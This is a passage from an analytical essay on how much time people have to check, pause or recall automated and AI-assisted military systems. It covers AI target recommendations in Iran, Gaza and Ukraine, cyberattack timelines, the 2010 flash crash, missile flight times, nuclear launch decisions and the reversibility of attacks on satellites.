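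AI's role in the strike is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and says retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Former officials who spoke to Semafor blamed human error, not AI, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

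Both accounts could be true. The warning sign had existed for more than six years, so there was far more time to intervene than is usual in automated warfare, and a glance at a current map might have been enough. But the person who saw the sign had no link to the people who chose the target. Tempo may have made this worse. The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If the sources are right, haste removed the last step at which someone might have checked.

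Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The military benefit of faster targeting is also doubtful. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The Iran war was still going on nearly nine months after it began. If faster targeting brought less advantage than its supporters expected, slower reviews would also sacrifice less of that advantage than they feared.

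### Gaza and Ukraine

Tech Brew quotes a former Israeli chief of staff as saying that one AI system used in Gaza could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. At that rate, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target.

The best-known figure for actual review time is much shorter. *"Lavender"* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person a different system had marked as a suspected militant. Officers reportedly used the time mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The figure comes from an anonymous source and may not be typical, but it suggests that a review can be brief because commanders trust the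 software, not only because the queue is long.

Ukraine's main system is Delta, which combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images and passes targets to drone crews. Two Ukrainian outlets reported different figures from the same New York Times investigation of August 2026. NV's headline was *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, while the newspaper Dzerkalo Tyzhnia reported a gap of seconds between detection and strike.

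The shorter figure may describe only the software's part. Denys Shmyhal, a senior Ukrainian official, told UNITED24 Media that Delta's AI detects 70% of enemy equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds. That is about 1% of a three-minute loop. The rest presumably goes to human decisions and the drone's flight, so even instant detection would barely shorten the loop.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives a daily count, equal to one hit every 13 seconds. Ukrainian troops also logged 1.8 million mission results in September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Reviewers check video of every drone that Ukrainian forces report shooting down. They do this afterwards, so they can take as long as they need and can find patterns of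 mistakes, but they cannot stop the strike.

All these figures come from a government at war that has good reason to advertise its technology.

### Months of preparation, seconds of effect

Cyberattackers may spend months finding a way into a network and studying it, then trigger an effect that is over in seconds.

The hackers behind the NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017, whom Western governments later identified as Russian military intelligence, hid a back door in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. Researchers at the security company ESET traced the first tampered update to 14 April, more than ten weeks before the attack. Once triggered, the malware spread on its own and made the computers it reached unusable. Andy Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

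The table gives timings for each phase.

| Phase | What researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | NotPetya, first tampered update to attack | 74 days |
| Going unnoticed | Median time before a victim learned of an intruder, 2024 (Mandiant) | 11 days |
| First spread | Average time for criminals to move from the first computer to another, 2025 (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes |
| First spread | Fastest case in the same year (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds |
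| Worm growth | Doubling time of Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes |
| Worm growth | Doubling time of Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds |

Mandiant and CrowdStrike are security companies that investigate break-ins, so their figures describe their own cases. CrowdStrike's average was 48 minutes in 2024. The 29-minute average is close to the 20 to 30 minutes that safety guidance allows a plant operator who has already received an alarm.

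A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. If a team took half an hour to respond to the Code Red worm, the number of infected machines would have less than doubled in that time. The number infected by Slammer grew elevenfold in 30 seconds, and one infected computer could in theory become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer slowed as it overloaded the networks carrying it, but David Moore and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

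The attackers may be unable to intervene either. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), describes Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium plant. It needed human help to get inside, but from then on it manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers.

Defenders have nearly all their useful time before an attack begins. NotPetya's victims had ten weeks in which someone could have found the back door, but less than a minute once the attack began. The earlier time helps only if defenders are looking for signs of an intrusion, and a median of 11 days before discovery suggests that they miss many of them.

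AI is now shortening the slow phase of a cyberattack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would mean more attacks on systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, a notice from Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre, warns that attackers can already find and exploit weaknesses more easily and quickly.

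Shortening the preparation for an attack reduces the time people have to intervene more than a faster worm would. In 2003 the final effect was already too fast for people to stop, but they could still act during the weeks of preparation. More frequent attacks also lengthen the defenders' queue of alarms, which leaves less time to investigate each one.

### The flash crash

The problem of machines reacting to other machines arose in stock markets before it arose in warfare. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell to about 9% below its opening level, with much of the drop occurring within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

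The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, an investment fund started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. At that pace, they would trade nearly 58,000 contracts in the 30 seconds that one human decision might take.

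At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Nobody could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. The pause helped because it interrupted the loop and gave buyers a moment to return. (Waiting would probably have helped the Patriot crew in the Tornado case too.)

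Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The SEC then introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved by 10% within five minutes. A newer system replaced it from 2013. It blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015 the new system paused trading nearly 1,300 times, and some traders blamed the pauses for adding to the confusion.

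Automated weapons can get caught in the same kind of loop as trading programs, in which each system follows its own rules sensibly enough but the rules interact in a way that causes damage. An exchange can stop the loop by halting all buyers and sellers at once, because every order passes through its computers, and it can cancel the worst trades afterwards. In war, no authority can freeze both sides' weapons for five seconds or cancel a missile strike. Traders also accept the pause because they know rivals cannot trade through it, while a navy that stopped shooting would have no assurance that its enemy would stop too.

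### Pauses that one side can build alone

A closer parallel from finance is the failure at the brokerage Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders into the market. According to the SEC, the firm made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight for lacking adequate limits in its systems. A military could also set such limits without anyone else's cooperation, for example by making a weapon stop after a certain number of shots until a person approves more.

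A pause on one side can slow the whole exchange. In the earlier example, suppose one system still replies in two seconds but the other waits 30 seconds for a person. Together they then make three moves in the first minute instead of 30. If each reply is 20% stronger than the last, the clash after a minute is 1.7 times as strong as the opening incident, instead of 237 times.

This works only if the enemy's system is reacting. If it is carrying out a planned attack and fires every two seconds regardless, it gets 15 unanswered shots during the pause. A navy could reduce that danger by letting its ships keep intercepting incoming missiles automatically but making them wait for a person's decision before firing back at the launcher. Interception protects the crew and, unlike return fire, gives the other side little new to respond to. The rule would not have saved the Super Hornet, however, because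 the crew of Gettysburg believed they were intercepting a missile.

If an enemy learns that a launcher stops after eight shots, it can send eight cheap decoys first. Commanders could keep the limit secret and vary it, or have the launcher stop when there are signs of a mistake, such as a friendly reply from an aircraft that the system has labelled hostile.

Pauses might also weaken deterrence, because in theory a threat that nobody can call off is more frightening. The Lowy Institute retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically at any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. Horowitz thinks it would be hard to convince Moscow that the ships were autonomous. If an opponent cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous, a hidden pause would weaken deterrence very little.

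Attackers can slow down most easily, because they choose when to strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence. It did not need Iran's agreement to do this. For targets that cannot move, a commander could go further and limit how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour. At 40 seconds per check, the limit would be 90, and the software's remaining recommendations would wait.

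Network defenders need the opposite arrangement, because waiting for a person lets the attack spread. Their software has to act first and have a person review the action afterwards, for example by cutting a suspicious computer off from the network within a second. If the software is wrong, a person can usually reconnect the computer later. If a worm doubles every 8.5 seconds, waiting 30 seconds for approval would leave eleven infected computers instead of one.

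## Flight time and the chance to recall a weapon

If a missile is fired at the wrong aircraft, people have at most the missile's flight time to correct the mistake, and usually less, whereas they can later reconnect a computer that defence software wrongly disconnects.

Flight time creates two windows. The attacker can use it for recall, which means aborting, diverting or disarming the weapon after launch. The people under attack can use it to work out what is coming and respond. Both windows are shorter than the flight:

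attacker's window = last abort point − first sign of the mistake

defender's window = last moment when a defence can work − moment of detection

Suppose a missile flies for 10 minutes and accepts orders until one minute before impact. If the attackers discover after four minutes that they chose the wrong building, they have five minutes to stop it. If the defenders detect the missile after seven minutes and must fire an interceptor at least 30 seconds before impact, they have two and a half minutes to fire.

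Better sensors give defenders more time to react, even when the missile's flight time stays the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russian territory to the United States at around 30 minutes. The early-warning radars that the US deployed during the Cold War gave 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, so half the flight was over before anyone could react. Satellites that detect a rocket's hot exhaust followed in the early 1970s. The physicist Frankel (1990) wrote in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that news of a Soviet launch probably reached American command centres within a minute. The satellites therefore almost doubled the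 warning time.

### How long weapons take to arrive

The table compares times from firing to effect. The times for weapons in space come from Reesman and Wilson of the Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation. The computed rows divide an assumed distance by an assumed average speed, so they show the rough scale and not the performance of any particular weapon.

| Weapon | Assumed distance and speed | Time to effect | Basis |
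|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at an armoured vehicle | 50 to 500 m at 250 m/s | 0.2 to 2 s | Computed |
| Laser | 10 km, beam held on target | 2 to 10 s | Assumed |
| Artillery shell | 5 to 30 km at 350 m/s | 14 to 86 s | Computed |
| Small attack drone | 2 to 15 km at 28 m/s | 1 to 9 min | Computed |
| Hypersonic missile | 500 to 2,000 km at 1,700 m/s | 5 to 20 min | Computed |
| Missile fired at a satellite in low orbit | – | can be under 10 min | Reesman and Wilson |
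| Nuclear missile from a submarine near the US coast | – | about 15 min | Congressional Research Service |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | – | about 30 min | Congressional Research Service |
| Cruise missile | 300 to 2,500 km at 250 m/s | 20 min to 2.8 h | Computed |
| Loitering munition | – | more than 2.5 h for Harpy | Scharre |
| Missile fired at a geostationary satellite | – | can be under 5 h | Reesman and Wilson |
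| Satellite manoeuvring towards another | – | hours to weeks | Reesman and Wilson |

An active protection system such as Trophy has to defeat a rocket that is in the air for two seconds or less, so nobody can approve each shot. People can only decide beforehand when to switch the system on and how close friendly soldiers may stand.

A laser beam crosses 10 km in about 0.03 milliseconds, but it has to heat one spot for several seconds before the target fails. An operator who notices a mistake during those seconds can switch the beam off, and the target may survive with a scorched surface.

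Distance often affects flight time more than the type of weapon does. A cruise missile fired from 30 km away arrives in two minutes, sooner than a small drone launched from 5 km. Over 2,000 km, the hypersonic missile in the table takes about 20 minutes and the ordinary cruise missile over two hours. Buyers of hypersonic missiles want to deny the defender that extra time, but they also lose most of their own time to change their minds.

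### A missile below the horizon

Sea-skimming missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar. The distance at which they come into view depends on the two heights:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

Both heights are in metres, and the factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea at a range of 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. The missile needs 92 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and 31 seconds at 900 metres a second.

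The same horizon limits the attacker. If the firing ship's antenna is also 20 metres up, the ship loses direct radio contact once the missile is 28 km away. The next table splits up a 150 km flight, assuming the missile stays at 5 metres throughout.

| Part of the flight | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 28 km | 92 s | 31 s | Attacker |
| Middle 95 km | 316 s | 105 s | Nobody, without a relay |
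| Last 28 km | 92 s | 31 s | Defender |
| Whole flight | 500 s | 167 s | |

For more than 60% of the flight, then, neither side can intervene. The attacker could close this gap by relaying orders through a satellite or an aircraft, which would give it several times as long to act as the defender has. The defender doesn't have that option, and its best way to gain time is to place its radar higher.

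Suppose the target ship must fire its interceptor at least 10 seconds before impact, and its crew needs 30 seconds to notice the missile, decide and fire. The crew has 52 seconds to spare against the slower missile but is nine seconds late against the faster one. Doubling the radar's height to 40 metres extends its range only to 35 km, and the crew would still be about a second late against the faster missile. A radar aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship could detect the missile up to 235 km away, which covers the whole flight and leaves a margin of about two minutes even against the faster missile.

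Without such an aircraft, a captain who expects fast missiles has good reason to let the ship's system fire by itself. That protects the crew from real missiles but exposes friendly jets to the kind of mistake Gettysburg made, because the crew has no more time to assess a false track than a real one.

A defender who fires also has a limited time to recall the weapon. If the ship fires at a contact 28 km away that is closing at 300 metres a second, and its interceptor averages 800, the two meet after 25 seconds. If the crew waits until the contact is 20 km away, they meet after 18. Waiting gives the crew about 25 more seconds to identify the contact and shortens the recall window by only seven. That seems worthwhile against a slow missile, but a fast one leaves the crew no time to wait.

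### Six and a half minutes under water

A torpedo travelling at 50 knots (25.7 metres a second) takes about six and a half minutes to reach a stationary ship 10 km away. If the ship is already steaming directly away at 20 knots, the torpedo takes almost 11 minutes and has to travel nearly 17 km, which may be further than its fuel allows.

The ship's crew gets only part of that time, because they first have to hear the torpedo. If their sonar picks it up at 3 km, a stationary ship has just under two minutes left. That is still nearly four times as long as with the fast missile.

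If the torpedo trails a guidance wire, the attacking submarine's crew can intervene during almost the whole run. As long as the wire holds, they can turn the torpedo away or shut it down with no noticeable delay. Without a wire, they would have to rely on a much slower acoustic link. But a submerged crew usually knows its target only by sound, and the torpedo's own sonar provides echoes that don't identify the target. The crew may therefore have six minutes to correct a mistake but get no information in that time that would reveal it.

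### What a recall order has to do

A recall works only if the order reaches the weapon and the weapon can then do something harmless. Both conditions fail more often than one would expect from the flight times.

A torpedo's wire can break, and a submarine's crew may cut it to turn sharply or reload the tube. The torpedo then searches for its target with its own sonar.

Many loitering munitions send video to an operator, who can call off the attack, send the munition round again or pick another target. The useful time to intervene may be only the final dive. A dive from 500 metres at 50 metres a second takes 10 seconds. If a child steps into view halfway down, the operator has five seconds, less the time the munition needs to pull out. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to an alarm, so an operator already watching the screen might stop the attack in time, but one supervising five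 munitions probably would not. Harpy's operators may be unable to recall it at all.

Controllers can give some cruise missiles a new target in flight through a two-way satellite link. Older ones follow a route loaded before launch. A missile that turns away still has to come down somewhere, so planners need an empty place within its remaining range. Frankel suggested sending a recalled cruise missile out over an ocean and making it climb, so that other countries could see it had turned.

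A cruder method works for certain ship-launched missiles, which home on the ship's radar waves as they reflect off the target. If the crew switches off the radar beam, the missile loses its guidance. Investigators may have meant this when they asked whether Gettysburg's crew had switched off the second missile's guidance. An unguided missile can still do harm, but over open sea it will probably miss.

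Ordinary artillery shells can't be recalled, and few people object, partly because little can change at the target in a minute. McFarland offers a way to generalize that reasoning by treating the legal duty to keep control as risk management. The responsible commander has to watch for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of an unlawful result, and be able to respond to them. On that view, the case for a recall link gets stronger as flight time increases. A street that was empty at launch will probably still be empty 30 seconds later, but nobody could promise that it will be empty when a cruise missile arrives after two hours.

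Ballistic missiles fit this argument worst. Their engines burn for a few minutes at most, and the warheads then coast to the target on a path that nobody can change. An order could still disarm or destroy them, but as far as the public record shows, the United States has never put that capability on its nuclear missiles.

### Weapons against satellites

A missile can't be launched at a satellite until the satellite comes within reach. An undated US briefing slide, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a proposed weapon for which this wait would generally be an hour or less, and which would launch only on an order from the top of the government. Until launch, anyone in the chain of command can cancel the attack by telephone.

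After an anti-satellite missile is launched, the satellite's owners may have less than 10 minutes to respond. Reesman and Wilson note that the warhead carries little fuel for corrections, so a satellite that moves in time might escape. Its controllers first have to detect the launch, work out the target and send the satellite an order to move. With a single ground station, they would wait an average of 36 minutes for contact, on the assumptions used earlier, so for most launches the order would come too late.

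An attack by another satellite is much slower, because a satellite's speed depends on its altitude. It cannot simply accelerate to catch a target ahead of it in the same orbit. It has to move to a higher or lower orbit, drift until the target comes within reach and then return. Reesman and Wilson calculate that a satellite 500 km up needs at least four hours to reach a target on the opposite side of the Earth, and a geostationary one may need several days. Changing the tilt of an orbit is quick but uses a lot of fuel. A fact sheet from the Secure World Foundation, a US organisation that studies space security, describes a US test on 5 September 1986 in which two spacecraft launched together and began their collision course 205 minutes later.

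The Secure World Foundation (2025) estimates that a target's owners would get at least hours of warning in low orbit and days in geostationary orbit, unless the attacker is already in a very similar orbit. That exception is a large one, because an interceptor can lie dormant for a long time before it approaches, according to the foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). An attacker that has matched the target's orbital plane can pass 100 km away and look harmless, then close in with one small burn. The attacker's owners may have prepared for months in full view without clearly revealing their intent.

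Close approaches are also routine. American inspection satellites came within 15 km of Russian, Chinese, Pakistani and Nigerian satellites between 2016 and 2021, according to the Secure World Foundation, and attacked none of them. When one approached the Chinese satellite SJ-20 in August 2020, SJ-20 quickly moved away. Moving away works, but it uses fuel that is hard to replace and interrupts the satellite's work. A rival could get much of the benefit of an attack just by approaching often.

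The attacker can call off the approach whenever it is in contact with its satellite, until the last burn. It may want to, because the approach takes weeks and the reason for the attack can disappear in that time. The collision leaves debris that the attacker cannot recall.

### Minutes for a president

Flight time also limits how long leaders have to respond to warning of a nuclear attack, where the stakes are far higher. No machine makes this decision for them, so the case offers a useful comparison by showing how a short window affects a process built around one person. US plans include an option called launch under attack, in which the president fires land-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before the enemy's warheads destroy them. The president therefore has to act within the flight time of the incoming missiles.

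The time left to decide is the flight time minus the time the other steps take. Detection takes up to a minute, according to Frankel. American land-based missiles fire two minutes after the order, according to the late Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command cited in a Congressional Research Service briefing. Analysts cited in the same briefing estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

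| Step | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min |
| Detecting and reporting the launch | −1 min | −1 min |
| Firing land-based missiles | −2 min | −2 min |
| Left for all other steps | 27 min | 12 min |
| President's decision, at most | −10 min | −10 min |
| Left for everyone else | 17 min | 2 min |

"Everyone else" includes the warning crews who must judge whether the attack is real, the officials who must get the president and advisers into a conference, and the commander who must explain the options. The president must also prove his or her identity with a code, and the missiles need time to get clear of their silos. If all this takes 17 minutes, an attack from a nearby submarine leaves a margin of −5 minutes, without counting any time for the president to decide.

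Other estimates leave less time. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" of the 30. NTI, a US group that works to reduce nuclear risks, allows 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together, depending on whether the response comes from submarines or from land. The figures differ because NTI subtracts only the launch procedures from the flight time, whereas Lewis also subtracts the time needed to confirm the attack, which takes up most of what remains.

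Even 10 minutes is only half the minimum time that safety guidance recommends for a plant operator, and the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Earlier alerts don't easily solve the problem because they can come with a risk of false warnings. The Nautilus Institute (2026), which obtained a redacted US Strategic Command instruction, reports that American warning doctrine for regional attacks accepts this risk in exchange for time to alert.

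Much of the pressure, however, comes from choosing to keep the option of a prompt launch. The 30-minute deadline applies to missiles in silos and to the command system, while submarines at sea could survive an attack and retaliate later. Critics therefore want to drop the prompt option. The National Security Archive (2019) describes how Odom, an early critic inside the government, advised cancelling it, partly because explosions from the first American salvo could destroy missiles sent after it. Defenders answer that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both options deters enemies better.

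In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) favor keeping the option. They recommend better warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications more likely to survive an attack. They also caution that more time doesn't guarantee a better decision, since groupthink, bad assumptions and information overload can ruin a slow decision too.

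Survivability seems the most valuable of their proposals. Faster briefings might save a president a minute or two, but a president who is confident that enough weapons, and the means to command them, would survive an attack does not face the 30-minute deadline and can wait to see whether anything explodes.

### Frankel's destruct signal

Blair said there is no way to reverse the president's order once it goes out. The missiles fly for about half an hour, but nobody can recall them in that time.

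Frankel thought this omission was strange. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render a weapon harmless or destroy it after an accidental or unauthorised launch. In 1990 he could find no American system for doing so, and no official study of one. Yet safety officers routinely stood ready to blow up test missiles that strayed, and one had destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters by remote control.

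He proposed putting a similar device on operational missiles. Sensors would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was unauthorised, the people with authority to launch would send a coded destruct signal by satellite, and the warhead would destroy itself in space. He calculated that a transmitter of only 12 watts in geostationary orbit could broadcast 50 different codes, six times each, within 10 minutes. Most of the cost would be in the satellites and in fitting receivers to warheads.

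The powered phase of a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile lasts no more than 250 seconds, according to the Secure World Foundation, and solid-fuelled missiles finish theirs sooner. Frankel doubted that people could detect a remote launch, establish that it was unauthorised and act on it so quickly. He therefore preferred to destroy the missile in the middle of its flight, high above the Earth, which allows more time.

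Disarming the warhead would have been cheaper, but the country in its path could not tell that it was disarmed and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted the other side to be able to observe the destruction, and its government to receive the missile's position and path at once. Radar could detect a conventional explosion, but a cheat might stage one. A very small nuclear explosion would give off X-rays that nobody could fake, but it would mean setting off a nuclear weapon in space.

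An enemy who captured the destruct signal could destroy a whole retaliatory strike in flight, so the missiles would no longer deter an attack. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran American land-based missiles in the Cold War, refused to fit destruct devices because of this risk.

Frankel replied that an enemy could not guess the signal, because each missile would respond only to its own random number of 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the receiver stopped accepting signals after 100 attempts, the chance of a lucky guess would be about one in 43 million. An eavesdropper could not learn the number when the missile base sent it to the control centre, because the base would first combine it with another random number used only once, a kind of encryption that more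 computing power does not help to break.

Theft of the codes by spies was harder to rule out. Frankel suggested changing the codes regularly and splitting them between sites, so that no single thief could get many. He also quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who told him that a president would want to hear "that there is no risk". In response, Frankel proposed a second signal, a disable code, that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. The control centre would send it after a deliberate decision to go to war, making any stolen destruct codes useless.

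This answer works well for a deliberate launch but less well for a launch on warning, when leaders would be most tempted to recall the missiles. Frankel argued that a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real. But they could use those minutes only if the missiles' receivers stayed on, and during that time an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the missiles.

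The extra 20 minutes might also encourage rash launches. Advisers who know that missiles can be aborted may recommend launching them on weaker evidence. It is less plausible that a leader would launch missiles as a bluff, intending to abort them. Frankel considered this and thought it unrealistic given the record of the previous 40 years.

If the United States launched on a false warning, Russia would see real missiles coming, and its leaders would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide how to respond. Even a successful American abort in the twentieth minute could come after a Russian launch. Recall is therefore useful only until the other side commits itself, which may be long before the missiles arrive, so a hotline to explain the mistake matters as much as a transmitter to send the abort signal. If one missile were launched by accident, a prompt call and seeing the missile explode might well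 be enough to reassure Russia, but a Russian leader would have little reason to believe the call if several hundred had been launched on purpose.

The United States is replacing many parts of its nuclear command network, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which cites an estimate of 250 separate systems. Adding a destruct link during that work would be cheaper than adding one afterward. Frankel's design makes most sense for an accidental launch of a single missile, which the 1971 agreement already obliges both countries to prepare for.

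## Which effects can be undone, how fast and at what cost

No order can undo the deaths a missile has caused, but a jammed radio link works again as soon as the jammer is switched off, so an order to stop jamming is still worth sending after the attack has taken effect. Reversibility, the degree to which someone can restore what an attack took away, depends on how much function returns, how long restoration takes, what it costs, and whether the attacker or the victim controls it.

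Asking how much function returns, how fast, at whose expense and under whose control is more useful than simply dividing effects into reversible and irreversible. CSIS's *Counterspace Weapons 101* (2019), a guide to ways of attacking satellites, describes strikes on ground stations as "irreversible, but not always permanent", because the owners can repair or rebuild them. Most of the function returns, but slowly, and the victim pays for the recovery and controls it.

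An attacker's ability to reverse an effect matters most when the attack was a mistake. A force that jams the wrong satellite can undo the damage by switching off the jammer, but if it wipes the wrong computers, recovery depends on whether the victim kept backups.

### Measuring what remains

A simple measure of reversibility compares what is still missing with what the attack took away:

share of harm remaining at time t = function still missing at time t ÷ function lost in the attack

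The share of the loss that remains starts at 100% and falls to zero if everything returns. The reversal time is how long this share takes to reach zero, or some low level that the victim can live with.

This measure leaves out harm done during the outage. Suppose an attack cuts off 1,000 terminals that receive air-raid warnings, and technicians restore them at a steady pace between the times in the table. Suppose also that people miss one warning for every 100 terminal-days of outage (a terminal-day is one terminal off for one day).

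| Time since the attack | Terminals still off | Share of harm remaining | Warnings missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 day | 400 | 40% | 7 |
| 7 days | 100 | 10% | 22 |
| 13 days | 0 | 0% | 25 |

The network is fully restored after 13 days, but by then people have missed 25 warnings and some of them may have died, so an analyst needs both columns.

Spoofing, in which an attacker sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, has the same problem. In 2013, according to CSIS, students at the University of Texas used a briefcase-sized device to send a yacht false GPS signals and steer it hundreds of metres off course. Switching off the device would restore the yacht's correct GPS position, but would not undo the damage if it had already hit a reef. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that Iran spoofed Starlink terminals during protests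 in January 2026 and briefly cut people off from the internet. The connection came back, but anyone who had needed it to call for help during the outage could not do so.

### Attacks on satellites

The table grades six kinds of attack. The judgements about how much function returns come from CSIS, but the last two columns are inferences from how each attack works.

| Attack | What returns | Reversal time | Cost to the victim | Who controls restoration |
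|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Everything | Until the jammer stops | Lost service | Mainly the attacker |
| Dazzling a camera with a laser | Everything | Until the beam stops, or soon after | Lost images | Mainly the attacker |
| Blinding a camera with a laser | Nothing | Until a replacement is in orbit | A new satellite | The victim |
| Seizing control by hacking | Everything or nothing | Minutes, or until a replacement is in orbit | From very little to a new satellite | The attacker at first |
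| High-powered microwaves | Everything or nothing | Varies with the damage | From very little to a new satellite | The victim |
| Physical destruction | Nothing | Until a replacement is in orbit, and possibly decades for debris | A new satellite, and danger to others | The victim for the satellite, nobody for the debris |

An attacker may intend a temporary effect and cause a permanent one. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) judges that low-power lasers at American sites could dazzle imaging satellites and "possibly blind" them. Only the satellite's operator can see the result, so a force that meant to dazzle a camera might ruin it and never find out. CSIS warns that attackers using microwaves may also be unable to control how badly they damage electronics.

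A hacker who gains control of a system may be able to choose whether the effects can be undone. In 2008 hackers reportedly gained control of NASA's Terra satellite twice, for two minutes in June and nine in October. They sent no commands, and the satellite was not harmed. A single harmful command might have permanently disabled it, perhaps before its operators could respond.

Armed forces have mostly kept to the reversible end of this range. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which covers 13 countries, finds that many are researching ways to attack satellites but that only non-destructive means are being used in current conflicts. The report's information ends on 28 February 2026, the day the Iran war began. Defense One (2026) later reported that US Central Command had announced the destruction of "Iran's equivalent of Space Command", but called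 it highly unlikely that American forces had destroyed any of Iran's few satellites. CSIS counts attacks on ground stations as attacks on space systems, so the foundation's finding may now hold only for attacks in orbit.

It is unclear how long the restraint will last. The Center for Global Security Research (2025) sees China focusing more on "soft-kill" weapons, which disable satellites without hitting them. But in October 2026 a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit the missile. The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) reports that the test created no debris, but US officials fear that China could use the same weapon against satellites.

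### Debris

Debris from a destroyed satellite also endangers countries that have no part in the conflict. Weapons tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have created a total of 6,904 catalogued pieces. By the foundation's 2026 count, 2,773 of them were still in orbit, so 40% of the harm remains, measured in pieces.

The debris falls slowly. Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) counted 2,920 pieces in orbit, 5% fewer than about a year earlier. At that rate, half of the remaining pieces would be gone in about 13 years. It will probably take longer, because the lowest pieces fall first and the rest are in thinner air, which slows them less.

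Altitude makes the biggest difference to how long debris from a destroyed satellite stays in orbit. China's 2007 test destroyed a weather satellite 865 km up and created 3,536 trackable pieces, over half of the total from all tests. The Secure World Foundation expects them to stay in orbit for decades (*Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*, 2024). When the United States shot down one of its own satellites at a much lower altitude in 2008, most of the debris left orbit within a week, according to CSIS. OECD's *Managing vulnerabilities, dependencies and sustainability risks of the space economy* gives a similar range for low orbits, from days to decades. An attacker in a war would have less choice of altitude, because the enemy decides how high its satellites fly.

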